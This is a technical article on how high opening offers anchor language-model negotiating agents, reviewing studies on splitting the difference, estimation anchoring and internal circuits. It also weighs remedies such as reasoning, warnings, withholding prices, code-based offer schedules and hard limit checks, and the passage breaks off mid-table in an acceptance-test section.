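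When the model opened, it offered 40 points in 253 of 260 games, so we can't tell how people would have responded to a higher or lower opening. Their response to the same opening did depend on who benefited. People accepted 86% of the model's offers below 50 points, about the same as for offers from other people. In a version where the model's points could determine another participant's pay, they accepted 98%. An agent that bargains for a named person may therefore succeed with a less generous opening than one that appears to bargain for nobody.

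Fu and colleagues also describe a study by Chen and Huang (2026), in which people acting as retailers negotiated wholesale prices and quantities with language-model suppliers. Most results resembled those of negotiations between people. The models obtained higher prices when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers. These conditions change both the stakes and the means of persuasion, so the result doesn't show that the model's first price caused the difference.

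Shen and Jin (2024), also described by Fu and colleagues, is more relevant to the effect of the opening offer. In its consumer scenarios, people adjusted their counteroffers less when an algorithm had made the offer than when a person had, because they assumed that the algorithm's price was more accurate and better informed. That response would be reasonable if selling agents set their prices from good market data, but it would cost buyers money if the agent had only been told to open high. A seller could exploit this by having a model deliver an inflated price that buyers would challenge if it came from a person.

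## Finding the cause: a shifted valuation or a habit of splitting the difference

A high opening offer can make an agent overpay by raising its valuation of the item. An agent can also overpay with its valuation unchanged, if it bases its offers on the gap between the two sides. Anyone trying to fix the agent needs to know which is happening, because better market data could correct a valuation but would do little for an agent that splits the difference with the seller whatever the item is worth.

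### How repeated halving carries the opening into the price

Suppose a seller asks $100 for a desk and the buyer offers $40. Each side then proposes the midpoint of the last two offers. The seller asks $70, the buyer offers $55, the seller asks $62.50, the buyer offers $58.75, and the offers converge on $60. If the seller opens at $140 and the buyer still replies with $40, the next offers are $90, $65, $77.50 and $71.25, and they converge on about $73.

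The general formula is:

final price = (first offer + 2 × second offer) ÷ 3

This is because the earlier of any two consecutive offers plus twice the later one always gives the same total. In the first sale, 100 + 2 × 40, 40 + 2 × 70 and 70 + 2 × 55 all equal 180. Once the offers meet at a single price, the total is three times that price, so the price is $60.

Each extra dollar in the opening therefore adds 33 cents to the price, although the buyer's valuation of the desk hasn't changed. The counteroffer affects the price twice as much as the opening does, so a buyer who expects halving can cancel the effect by lowering the counteroffer 50 cents for each extra dollar in the opening. A counteroffer of $20 to the $140 opening brings the price back to $60. If the counteroffer instead rises by 25 cents for each extra dollar, the final price rises by 50 cents.

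A seller does even better if she opens at $140 and never moves, because a buyer who keeps splitting the difference will offer $40, $90, $115 and so on toward $140 unless he has a firm limit. The habit makes an agent vulnerable to counterparts who concede slowly as well as to those who open high. A test that looks only at the first counteroffer can also miss the habit, since that offer was $40 in both sales.

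### Whether models really split the difference

Bianchi and colleagues found that GPT-4's offers, as buyer and as seller, correlated strongly with the average of the two offers before them, and concluded that the model splits the difference. The correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because in ordinary haggling nearly every new offer falls between the last two. A buyer who moved only a fifth of the way toward the seller each time would also make offers that correlate with that average.

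It is more informative to calculate how much of the gap the buyer closes with each offer:

share of gap closed = (new offer − buyer's last offer) ÷ (seller's latest price − buyer's last offer)

A buyer who always splits the difference closes 50% of the gap between their previous offer and the asking price every time. In the baseline apartment dialogue in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, GPT-4o raised its offer from $1,530 to $1,900 when the seller was asking $2,300, which closed 48% of the gap. Against the anchoring seller, who was asking $2,650, it made the same $1,900 offer, which closed only 33% of the gap and fell short of the $2,090 midpoint. In these two conversations, GPT-4o seems to have used a figure of its own, and the near-halving in the baseline was probably a coincidence.

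*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* describes a buyer that proposed a price and then made lower offers. Splitting the difference can't lower a buyer's offers while the seller is asking for more than the buyer has offered.

Bianchi and colleagues also suspected that their GPT-4 buyers with very high limits were splitting the difference. These buyers had countered above the seller's asking price in 41% of trials, and telling the model to be self-interested did not significantly change this. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 treated meeting in the middle as necessary for success. A buyer making its first counteroffer has no earlier offer of its own to average with the seller's price, but the model might have used its limit instead. If the seller asks 50 and the buyer would pay up to 400, the halfway point is 225. But a buyer that always reasoned this way would have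 countered above the asking price nearly every time, so this explains at most some of the trials.

People also split the difference, on eBay and elsewhere. Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *Splitting the Difference in Incomplete‐Information Bargaining*, found that negotiators favour the midpoint of the last two offers when bargaining over used cars, insurance claims, trade tariffs and auto-rickshaw rides. The other side was more likely to accept such offers and less likely to leave. A model may well have learned this habit from human writing.

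### Irrelevant numbers and shifted judgments

Psychological accounts of human anchoring are mostly about judgment, which experimenters can study in a model without any bargaining. They put an irrelevant number before a factual question. There are no opposing offers, so a habit of splitting the difference can't explain a change in the answer.

Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, gave six small, old models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, variations on the wheel-of-fortune question. In one variation, Valencia-Clavijo told each model that a spinner had stopped at 10 or 65, asked whether the percentage of Asian countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for a guess. Each model's estimate was the average of all answers from 0% to 100%, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each.

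The six models each answered five questions, with two pairs of numbers per question, for a total of 60 comparisons. The higher number raised the estimate in 58 of them. The numbers in each pair were 55 points apart. On average, the higher number raised the estimates of Google's Gemma-2B by 24 points, an anchoring index of 44%, and those of Microsoft's Phi-2 by less than 6 points, an index of 10%.

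Both exceptions came from Llama-2-7B, which was generally erratic. It put the Asian share at 40% when the spinner stopped at 10 and at 78% when the spinner stopped at 15. A five-point difference is very unlikely to have raised the estimate by 38 points, so some of this model's large shifts probably reflect instability. The prompts also asked every model to compare the true answer with the spinner's number, which may have made the number look like a hint.

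Valencia-Clavijo then removed parts of the prompt in every possible combination to measure how much the number contributed to the model's scores. In GPT-Neo-125M, the contribution was usually smaller for the higher number, even though the estimates rose. This can happen because the measure averages over all 101 possible answers, so it shows whether the number made percentages in general more likely, but not which ones.

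Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, dropped the comparison question. They gave each of 100 estimation questions nine lettered answer options. Each question followed a sentence saying that a slot machine had stopped on a low or a high number. The control prompt had the same sentence with a string of Xs in place of the number. They also reshuffled the options 20 times per question, so that a preference for a particular letter couldn't explain the results.

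They tested two families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the values set during training). Each family included a base model, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow instructions. The table shows how far the average answer moved, as a percentage of the range of options.

| Model | After a low number | After a high number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
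| Llama-3.1-8B, base | −3.5% | +4.2% | 7.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | −6.3% | +2.3% | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | −11.2% | +13.4% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | −14.1% | +20.2% | 34.3% |

The options ran roughly from the low number to the high one, so the total is close to an anchoring index. For one question, with a true answer of 27 days and slot-machine numbers of 15 and 49, a shift of 20.2% would be about 7 days.

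However, the slot machine's number was always one of the nine options, so a model might favour an option because it has just processed the same digits, without any broader change in its estimate. The format clearly mattered, because with only two options the high number moved the instruction-tuned Qwen's average answer down by 42% of the range instead of up. A negotiating agent doesn't choose from a list of options, so these percentages don't carry over to its valuations.

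### Tracing the number inside the model

Owusu and colleagues wanted to find out which parts of a model carry the influence of the slot machine's number. Their single measure of that influence was the logit of the correct option minus the logit of the option that matched the slot machine's number. Logits are the raw scores that a model gives each possible next word or letter before it converts them into probabilities.

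Suppose the correct option scores 5 in the control prompt and the slot machine's option scores 2. The difference is 3, which makes the correct option about 20 times as likely as the other. If the slot-machine sentence changes the scores to 4.5 and 3, the difference falls to 1.5. The model still gets the question right, but the correct option is now only about 4.5 times as likely. On average, the difference fell in all four models, by between 0.12 and 7.1.

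The team then looked for a circuit, a small set of connections inside the model that accounts for this fall:

1. They ran the model on the control prompt and on the slot-machine prompt and recorded the signals passing between its components.
2. They scored each connection by how much its signal changed between the two runs and by how strongly that change would affect the logit difference.
3. They held the highest-scoring connections at their control values and gave all the others their values from the slot-machine run.
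4. They measured how much of the lost logit difference came back.

Holding a selected 5% of the connections at their control values recovered between 41% and 100% of the loss, depending on the model and on whether the number was low or high. Holding a random 5% recovered almost nothing, and selecting whole components instead of connections worked much less well. The influence therefore seems to travel through particular connections, with no single faulty part to remove.

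About two-thirds of the connections in the circuit for low numbers also appeared in the one for high numbers. Each circuit also worked well on the opposite kind of number, so a repair might not need to treat inflated and lowball prices separately. Further training is a bigger obstacle. For low numbers, the base Qwen's own circuit restored 92% of the loss, while the circuit from its instruction-tuned version restored only 29%. A developer who weakened certain connections would have to check the repair again after each round of training.

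These routes run through different layers in different model families. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) swapped internal signals in Llama-3.1-8B on ten questions and found that the anchor mattered only in the layers before the middle of the model. Owusu and colleagues also found the anchor's influence concentrated in Llama's early layers, but in Qwen it was strongest from the middle layers onward.

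The circuits also describe only one measure, the logit difference, which doesn't always follow the model's behaviour closely. For the instruction-tuned Llama with high numbers, the fall in the logit difference correlated at only 0.18 with the shift in the average answer. Across the other models and numbers, the correlations ranged from 0.29 to 0.75.

### What small models can tell us about larger ones

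Researchers use small models for this work because they can download them and inspect every signal. The results show that a number can shift a language model's answer without any bargaining motive, so a number could also shift a negotiating agent's valuation. They don't show how large the shift would be in the much bigger models that companies use as agents.

Huang and colleagues give some idea of how size matters. They asked 40 questions, such as how much a pelican weighs, with and without an irrelevant sentence about a slot machine. In another 60 questions, the model first had to say whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number. The table shows the percentage of questions where they judged the number had a clear effect.

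| Model | Irrelevant number | Number the model had to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | 5% | 33% |

The two columns use different criteria, so results can be compared only within a column. The first column also counts any large change in the answer, even one away from the slot machine's number. Still, the larger models were much better at disregarding irrelevant numbers and only slightly better at resisting numbers they had to think about. A seller's asking price is the second kind, because an agent has to compare it with its own valuation to reply, so a model that ignores a slot machine's number could still be swayed by an asking price.

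Confidence matters as well as size. Owusu and colleagues summarise earlier work by Owusu and Feldman (2026), which found that models can resist anchors when they are confidently wrong, while unsure models remain susceptible even when they are right. Bose's tests on familiar and invented questions suggest the same. Resisting an anchor therefore doesn't prove that a model's valuation is good. An agent that is certain a $10,000 van is worth $13,000 will resist a $16,000 opening offer but may still overpay.

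### The pull of round numbers

Models favor some numbers even when nobody has mentioned them. In Ríos and colleagues' experiment, sellers' opening offers bunched at 50, and other multiples of 5 were also popular. The researchers call this semantic anchoring, although no earlier number influenced the offers. The models seem to have chosen a familiar figure instead of working out a price from their costs.

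Liang and Xu saw something similar in their supply negotiations. The buyers' median opening price per unit was 40 whether demand was high or low, although the equilibrium prices differ.

Sellers with costs of 21 and 39 might both open at 50, so a buyer who knows about this tendency should infer almost nothing about the seller's cost from that opening and should barely respond to it.

Rounding also makes the cause of a bad deal harder to find, because it distorts small changes in an agent's valuation. Suppose an agent rounds its offers to the nearest $5. If a higher opening raises its valuation from $143 to $146, it offers $145 both times and appears unaffected by the opening. If its valuation rises from $147 to $148, its offer jumps from $145 to $150, and a $1 shift looks like a $5 one. These errors tend to cancel out over a few dozen items with different values, but with a single item they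 can hide a small effect or make it look several times larger.

### Asking for a valuation before and after the opening

A direct way to tell a shifted valuation from a midpoint habit is to ask the agent privately what the item is worth before and after it hears the opening offer, then compare any change in its answer with the change in its counteroffer. The agent should have to estimate the item's value, because an agent with a stated limit of $200 can simply repeat "$200" each time. The used delivery van from the earlier example works better, with similar listings in the prompt and an explanation that a computer picks the asking price at random.

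As in the bicycle test, the tester uses copies of the conversation, here one from just before the opening offer and one from just after it. In each copy, the tester asks the model for the most the van is worth to the principal. In some runs the seller's message should contain no price, to show how much the valuation changes between messages even without an offer.

Suppose three agents all value the van at $10,000 beforehand, and the seller asks either $12,000 or $14,000.

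| Agent | Valuation after $12,000 | Valuation after $14,000 | Counteroffer after $12,000 | Counteroffer after $14,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted valuation | $10,400 | $10,800 | $8,320 | $8,640 |
| Midpoint habit | $10,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 | $10,000 |
| Both | $10,400 | $10,800 | $9,120 | $10,240 |

The agent with the shifted valuation always offers 80% of what it thinks the van is worth. The agent with the midpoint habit offers the midpoint between the asking price and a target of $6,000. The agent with both faults also offers the midpoint, but its target is 60% of its valuation, so the target rises with the valuation.

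For the agent with both faults, the counteroffer rises by $1,120 between the two openings. To measure how much each cause contributes, the tester keeps the opening fixed and changes the listings until the agent's valuation rises by $400. If the counteroffer goes up by $120, the shifted valuation accounts for $120 of the original rise and the habit of splitting the difference accounts for the other $1,000.

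Researchers should ask the agent "What is the most this van is worth to your client?" rather than "What is a fair price?", which could lead it to consider the seller's position. They should also ask a separate copy of the agent to estimate the lowest price the seller would accept, because an agent might keep its valuation and still offer more if it now thinks the seller's limit is higher. Drawing that inference from a random asking price is also a mistake, but a different one from shifting the valuation or habitually splitting the difference.

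A model's stated valuation may also have little to do with how it chooses its offers. Cosentino and colleagues found that agents with information about the other side's preferences described them accurately and early in their written reasoning, but this did not reliably get them better deals. Although those agents were judging what the other side wanted, not what the car was worth, an agent could just as easily give a sound valuation in private and ignore it when bargaining.

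For this reason the tester should also run a version that fixes the valuation, telling the agent that an independent appraiser has valued the van at $10,000 and that it should use that figure. If the counteroffer still rises with the opening, and the agent still answers $10,000 when asked what the van is worth, a shifted valuation is very unlikely to be the cause. If the rise disappears, a shifted valuation was probably the cause, although the instruction may also have made the agent firmer in general.

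The habit of splitting the difference needs a separate test because it may appear only after the first counteroffer. The tester keeps the opening price at $14,000 and picks the seller's second price at random, for example $11,000, $12,000 or $13,000. An agent that splits the difference will raise its second offer by 50 cents for each extra dollar in the seller's second price. The tester would miss this habit if that price were the same in every run, as in the bicycle script.

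Sometimes the final price will rise even though the valuation and all the counteroffers stay the same. The tester should then check whether the opening offer affects which prices the agent accepts, by having sellers with different openings make the same final offer.

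## Reducing susceptibility: reasoning, warnings, prompts and fixed limits

A builder can try to make an agent less susceptible by changing a setting, adding instructions to the prompt, or controlling what the model sees and decides. Settings and instructions take minutes to try, but the evidence for them is mixed. Making a decision without the other side's number takes more engineering, but the number then can't sway it. Most studies of these remedies measure average losses or single judgments, not how counteroffers change with a randomly chosen opening offer, so a builder still has to test the remedy on the actual agent.

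### More reasoning before each reply

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, and developers can often choose how long it is. In its Craigslist negotiations, *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* replaced the GPT-4o buyer with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and kept GPT-4o as the seller. It also replaced the Qwen2.5 buyer with QwQ, a reasoning model that Alibaba built on Qwen2.5, and kept Qwen2.5 as the seller. The table converts the buyers' average utilities into prices on a scale where 0% is the buyer's target and 100% is the seller's.

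| Buyer | Ordinary seller | Anchoring seller | Anchoring seller, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 99% | 95% |
| o1 | 55% | 83% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 | 70% | 97% | 84% |
| QwQ | 50% | 67% | 49% |

Against an anchoring seller, QwQ lost 0.26 in utility and Qwen2.5 lost 0.41, a statistically significant difference. o1 lost 0.40, about the same as GPT-4o's 0.38. o1 did better than GPT-4o only when both received a warning, losing 0.20 to GPT-4o's 0.32. QwQ lost nothing when it received a warning.

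Both reasoning models also got better prices from ordinary sellers, so they were tougher buyers in general. The o1 result shows that a tougher buyer doesn't necessarily lose less to a seller who anchors. That comparison may be a little unfair to o1, because GPT-4o's baseline price was already high, which left GPT-4o less room to lose.

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, found no benefit from reasoning. The study tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba for six biases, with five managerial scenarios for each. In the anchoring scenarios, the models picked an answer from a numbered scale, with or without an irrelevant number in the text. The anchoring score is the average shift toward that number as a share of the whole scale. It was positive for every model and averaged +0.163, or about 1.6 steps on an 11-option scale.

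Kraishan limited the reasoning models to 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning and recorded how many they used. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged only 620 tokens under the highest limit. GPT-5.1 used about 117, roughly a short paragraph, at every setting above zero. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 did not follow the limits and averaged between 1,074 and 1,617. Within these narrow ranges, anchoring did not reliably decline as the models reasoned more. The experiment does not show how several thousand more tokens would affect GPT-5.1.

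The two studies may not contradict each other, because their tasks differ. The anchoring sellers on Craigslist opened high, and in the published example the seller also conceded less. A buyer that reasons can restate its target and hold out for it. Kraishan's models each made a single judgment without an opponent. If reasoning mainly helps a buyer resist a tough seller, it would reduce the losses in the first study and make no difference in the second.

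QwQ's advantage over Qwen2.5 may come from its different training rather than from the reasoning it does before each reply. Kraishan made a cleaner comparison by switching reasoning on and off within the same Claude and GPT-5.1 models, but five scenarios are too few to rule out a modest benefit from reasoning. The lowest anchoring score of the seven, +0.11, came from the reasoning version of Qwen3, and the highest, +0.20, came from Claude without reasoning.

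Earlier research is also divided. Jhang notes that Huang and colleagues found less anchoring in reasoning models, while Lou and Sun (2026) found that it persisted in stronger GPT models even when they reasoned step by step.

Reasoning makes each reply slower and more expensive, although it can shorten the negotiation. When Liang and Xu varied GPT-5.2's reasoning effort between low, medium and high, more effort led to faster agreements but didn't change how the two sides split the surplus. The model was negotiating against itself, so any advantage from more reasoning may have cancelled out.

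### Warning the agent

Takenami and colleagues also warned buyers that the seller would use the anchoring effect. The warning helped all four ordinary models get better prices, but none got back to its baseline. GPT-4o recovered 16% of the utility it had lost to the anchoring seller, GPT-4 24%, Llama 3 30% and Qwen2.5 49%. Warnings have helped people somewhat less.

The warning also told the buyer to focus on its target price, consider a counteroffer near its ideal price, and ask the seller to justify a high opening. Any of these instructions could have produced the improvement, and the last could backfire. In the apartment negotiation, GPT-4o was given the warning and asked which features justified the $2,850 opening. The seller praised the floor plan and the friendly neighbourhood, GPT-4o agreed that these added value, and it eventually paid $2,400. Given the same warning, o1 bought the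 apartment for $1,950.

A buyer told to focus on its target would probably pay less to any seller. The experiment needed a fourth condition, with a warned buyer and an ordinary seller, to show whether the warning reduced susceptibility or just made the buyer tougher. If the warning lowers the average price by $100 against both anchoring and ordinary sellers, anchoring still raises the price by as much as it did before.

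A warning can also fail completely. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) studied models that grade texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts described the text as a revision and included an earlier score, which was actually a random number below the pass mark of 4. This lowered Claude 4.5 Sonnet's grades by 0.71 points on average and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, but hardly affected Llama-3.1-8B's. The team tested two remedies on one combination of model and task, step-by-step reasoning and an instruction to disregard the extra information, and neither reduced the effect.

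Part of the drop may have come from the models learning that the text had already failed once, rather than from anchoring in the usual sense. In the models the team examined closely, whether there was an earlier score mattered much more than how low it was. The warning did improve accuracy in a separate test on a company's classification data. Given these mixed results, it makes sense to test a warning on the agent's own task before relying on it.

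A warning costs almost nothing to add, but it may make the agent too suspicious of genuine evidence.

### Changing how the model arrives at a number

Some prompts change the steps that lead to an answer instead of giving a warning. Kraishan told models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. The anchoring score fell in all five scenarios, but the average fall was only 0.015, less than a tenth of the original 0.163, and it just missed statistical significance (p = .057). DeepSeek-V3's score rose. The instruction adds only one line to the prompt, but the likely gain is tiny. In a negotiation, it would also make the agent repeat the seller's price at every turn, and nobody knows whether that helps or hurts.

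Jhang asked models for five estimates instead of one, each with a weight for how likely the model thought it was, and took the weighted average. For the delivery van, an agent might answer like this:

| Estimate | $9,000 | $9,500 | $10,000 | $10,500 | $12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The weighted average is $10,100. The seller's $12,000 is one of the five candidates, but it has little influence on the result. The method can't help if the seller's price pulls all five candidates upward.

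When the prompt described the numbers as random, giving five estimates lowered the anchoring index of the small model Qwen3-8B from about 95% to 34% but raised that of the much larger gpt-oss-120B from 4% to 20%. Jhang reports these averages without a significance test. They suggest that the method can reduce anchoring in a model that more or less copies the number but increase it in one that was largely unaffected. The extra estimates may also reduce accuracy. In Jhang's later experiments on probability problems, asking for weights raised the average error by about 2 to 4 percentage points.

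Another format from the same project looks more promising for bargaining, though the evidence comes from a pilot with only four problems per condition. The model wrote its starting estimate, how far the new evidence should move it, and the final figure. GPT-4o-mini's average error on probability problems was 6.4 percentage points in this format, compared with 10.9 when it answered directly and 19.3 when it gave five estimates in any order. For the van, the three lines might be $10,000, plus $200, and $10,200. A reviewer could then see how much weight the agent gave the asking price, provided the agent used those figures to reach its answer.

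### Valuing the item before seeing the price

Instead of asking the model to resist the seller's number, a builder can withhold it until the agent has made its most important decisions:

1. One copy of the model receives the description of the item, recent sale prices and the principal's alternatives, but no asking price. It states a valuation and a first counteroffer.
2. The software stores both figures.
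3. A second copy, which does the negotiating, receives the seller's opening message together with the stored figures.

The opening offer can't influence the stored valuation, because the first copy never saw it. Jhang cites Christian and Mazor (2026), who distinguish telling a model to ignore information from preventing access to it. Only preventing access removes the need for the model to comply.

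In practice, the asking price can leak through the listing. A used-van listing usually shows it in the title, and the text may mention that the seller has cut it from $14,000. The software also has to choose comparable sales without using the asking price. If it searches for vans between $11,000 and $13,000 because this one is listed at $12,000, the market data will reintroduce the anchor.

Good market data is worth paying for in any case. Owusu and colleagues note that confident models resist anchors better. Recent sale prices give a model better reason to be confident.

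The main drawback of this design is that it discards any useful information in the asking price. The software can recover some of it by giving the asking price a fixed weight, such as the 0.1 that was right for the honest van seller. The principal chooses the weight before the negotiation, and the seller can't talk the agent into a larger one. If the seller produces real evidence, such as an inspection report, the software can remove any prices from it and send it to the first copy for a new valuation.

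A stored counteroffer also needs an exception for low opening prices. If the plan is to offer $140 for the bicycle and the seller asks $130, the agent should accept or offer less.

The apartment negotiations showed that fixing the first counteroffer doesn't protect the later ones or the price the agent accepts. To protect the whole negotiation, a builder also has to control the later offers.

### Calculating the offers outside the model

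Xia, He and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs*, took the prices away from the model altogether. In OG-Narrator, the fixed schedule of offers described earlier, the language model only writes the messages. The buyer's offer at turn t is

offer = (0.5 + 0.5 × t ÷ maximum number of turns) × budget

The buyer accepts as soon as the seller's price is no higher than the current offer. The seller's opening doesn't appear in the formula, so it can't affect the offers.

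Xia and colleagues tested the method with 930 Amazon products and ChatGPT as the seller. Without it, the buyers' average first bids were 81% to 100% of their budgets, and all 14 models lost money overall. With it, the first bid was always 50% of the budget, and every model made a profit. Deal rates in sales with a bargaining range rose from 14–62% to 76–90%. Even Phi-2, a small model with no training for conversation, closed 88% of these sales.

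Much of the gain came from facing a weak opponent, though. Buyers using the schedule took between 141% and 285% of the total surplus, which is possible only because ChatGPT often sold below cost. Buyers did less well against stronger sellers. Besides the low deal rate against DeepSeek described earlier, *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* reports an average of 43% for single products against Gemini 1.5 Pro, which bargained for a long time without agreeing.

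A fixed schedule doesn't fully protect the final price either. Suppose the bicycle buyer has a budget of $200 and ten turns, so the offers start at $100 and rise by $10 a turn. A seller who opens at $240 and comes down by $10 a turn meets the buyer at $170 on turn 7. If she opens at $280 and concedes at the same rate, they meet at $190 on turn 9. Each extra dollar in her opening raises the price by 50 cents, because the negotiation lasts longer and the buyer's scheduled offers keep rising.

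The builder can limit this by ending the schedule at a target price instead of the full budget. If the offers rise from $100 to only $160, the first seller sells for $150 on turn 9. The second is still asking $180 after ten turns, so there is no deal. The buyer has to decide whether the lower prices are worth losing an occasional deal.

Moving the calculation into code helps only if the code leaves out the other side's number. *FishBargain* (2025) describes a selling agent for the Xianyu marketplace that also separates prices from wording, but its price generator draws each counteroffer at random from a range based on the buyer's latest offer and the seller's lowest acceptable price. If a lower bid shifts that range down, buyers can gain by opening low, just as they could against a model that splits the difference. A developer can at least read and change the rule in the code, which is much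 harder to do with a tendency inside a model.

### Feedback on what a deal is worth

A fixed schedule can't respond to a seller who is about to leave. Oh and colleagues let the model keep choosing its own offers but tell it how to score a possible deal. The score combines whether the buyer got the product it wanted with two measures of price:

consumer surplus = (buyer's limit − price) ÷ (buyer's limit − seller's cost)

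negotiation power = (opening price − price) ÷ (opening price − seller's cost)

The buyer doesn't know the seller's cost and has to guess it from her concessions. In one example, the buyer guesses that the camera cost her $400. If the buyer's limit is $500 and the seller opens at $550, a price of $450 would give the buyer a consumer surplus of 0.5 and negotiation power of 0.67.

This approach avoided the lost deals. With six newer models as buyers, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average score for single products rose from 1.58 to 1.75, and the deal rate stayed at about 97%. Oh and colleagues scored the buyers with the same formula they had told the buyers to maximise, which favours the method. However, they report that average prices and profits showed the same trend.

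The feedback is a flawed remedy for anchoring, however, because it measures negotiation power from the seller's opening price. If she opens at $700 and the buyer pays $480, its negotiation power is 0.73, higher than when it paid $450 after the $550 opening. Each dollar saved also adds less to the score when the opening is higher. The feedback could therefore teach a buyer to value a discount from an inflated price. A builder could drop this measure and keep consumer surplus, or replace the opening price in the formula with a market price found beforehand.

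### A hard check on the limit

A program can compare each offer with the principal's limit before it goes out, however the offer was chosen. If the agent tries to pay $210 for the bicycle, the program blocks the message and prompts the agent for another. After a second failure, it hands the negotiation to a person. The check has to cover acceptances and the wording of messages too, since an agent could enter $190 in the price field and promise $210 in the text. The limit must also stay fixed during the negotiation. If the agent can revise it, an anchor can lead the agent to raise it, and the check will then approve the higher price.

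The strongest argument for such a check is that Liang and Xu found a 19.2% rate of loss-making contracts in their weakest tier of models, even though the prompts told every agent to reject such contracts. The rate for the flagship models was 0.0%. Most of the loss-making contracts came from two models without reasoning, GPT-4o-mini (a rate of 36.2%) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%). Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is in the same tier but can reason, had a rate of 2.9%.

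The flagships' 0.0% comes from self-play, but when Qwen3-Max sold to the flagships of OpenAI and Google, three of 480 contracts lost money for one side. That rate is low, but a company signing thousands of contracts would notice it, and the check costs very little to run.

When the program checks a buyer's contract, it should calculate expected sales under uncertain demand as well as compare two prices. Buyers in the main self-play experiment had to do this calculation, and 109 of the 138 losses fell on buyers who paid more than they could expect to earn from the goods. Sellers only had to add up known costs, and the other 29 losses fell on sellers who accepted less than those costs.

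Training can also teach a model to respect its limit. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a seller, using rewards that a program could verify. Its sales below cost fell from 14.8% to 0.0%, while other models without this training sold below cost in up to 38.3% of negotiations. Its deal rate also rose from 36% to 83%. The reported margins of error imply about 250 test negotiations, so a true error rate of around 1% could have gone unseen. A hard check, which needs no training, would still be useful behind a trained model.

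But stopping losses doesn't make an agent resistant to anchors. Suppose the bicycle agent has a $200 limit and tends to pay 25 cents more for each extra dollar in the seller's opening:

| Seller opens at | Price without the check | Price with the check | Buyer's gain with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| $240 | $165 | $165 | $35 |
| $320 | $185 | $185 | $15 |
| $400 | $205 | $200 | $0 |

When the seller opens at $400 instead of $240, an unprotected buyer pays $40 more and a buyer protected by the check pays $35 more, so the check saves $5. At a $320 opening, the buyer pays $20 more because of the anchor, but the check never activates. A log with no blocked offers is therefore not evidence that the agent resists anchoring.

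The principal can add a lower ceiling, say $165, and require a person to approve anything above it. In this example, the price then couldn't rise at all without approval. If sellers' limits are spread evenly between $100 and $180, about 19% of them couldn't accept $165 or less. Refusing those deals would lose the principal at most $35 on each, and reviewing them would let the principal still take the good ones. The ceiling has to come from market data that the principal collected before the seller named a price. Below the ceiling, the agent's offers can still rise with the seller's opening price.

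## Checking that an agent has become resistant and not only tougher

A remedy that gets an agent better prices may have made it less susceptible to opening offers, or only tougher. For example, both reasoning buyers in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* were tougher than the ordinary models, but only QwQ lost less to an anchoring seller, while o1 lost about as much as GPT-4o.

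Chance is unlikely to explain the o1 result. The published standard deviations imply that o1's loss was between 0.04 smaller and 0.08 larger than GPT-4o's. Either difference would be small compared with o1's advantage of 0.25 against ordinary sellers, where its average utility was 0.21 and GPT-4o's was −0.04.

One such counterexample does not show how toughness and susceptibility are related in general. Across the six models that Takenami and colleagues tested as buyers, the tougher ones, meaning those with higher utility against an ordinary seller, tended to lose more to an anchoring seller (correlation about 0.4). But with only six models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.9. The calculation also favours a positive correlation, because the loss is the ordinary utility minus the utility with an anchoring seller, so a lucky result against ordinary sellers raises both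 figures.

Zhang and colleagues compared 13 models on a related pair of traits, bargaining hard and keeping to one's own limit, and found that the traits varied independently. Z.AI's GLM-5.1 bargained hard but sometimes made offers beyond its limit when no good deal existed, while ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro compromised quickly but kept to its limit. Improving one bargaining trait in an agent may therefore not improve another.

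### The acceptance test

To judge a remedy, a tester can run the agent with and without it and check four things:

- The slope, or rise in the counteroffer for each extra dollar in the opening, falls to nearly zero when openings are arbitrary, including extreme ones.
- The agent still responds to openings that carry information.
- It still accepts fair offers.
- It still reaches agreement about as often when a deal would benefit both sides.

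Suppose the agent is buying a delivery van that it values at $10,000, which is also its limit. In one set of runs, the agent knows that a computer draws the seller's opening at random, so its counteroffer should not change with the opening, a slope of zero. In another set, the agent knows that the dealer always asks $2,000 more than an independent appraisal, and the principal will pay up to the appraised value. An opening $1,000 higher now means the van is worth $1,000 more. If the agent's policy is to offer 80% of the van's value, its counteroffer should rise by $800, a slope of 0.80.

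To test for fair offers, the seller names a firm price of $9,250 at the start. Her minimum is $8,500, so this price splits the surplus evenly. To measure agreement, the tester uses the same minimum and random openings of $10,500, $12,000, $16,000 and $20,000, each equally often. These are invented results for an agent with no remedy and with three different ones:

| Measure | No remedy | Flattens the slope | Lowers every counteroffer | Refuses openings above $11,000 |
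|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counteroffer after $12,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 | None |
| Counteroffer after $20,000 | $9,600 | $8,080 | $8,600 | None |
| Slope, random openings | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.20 | None |
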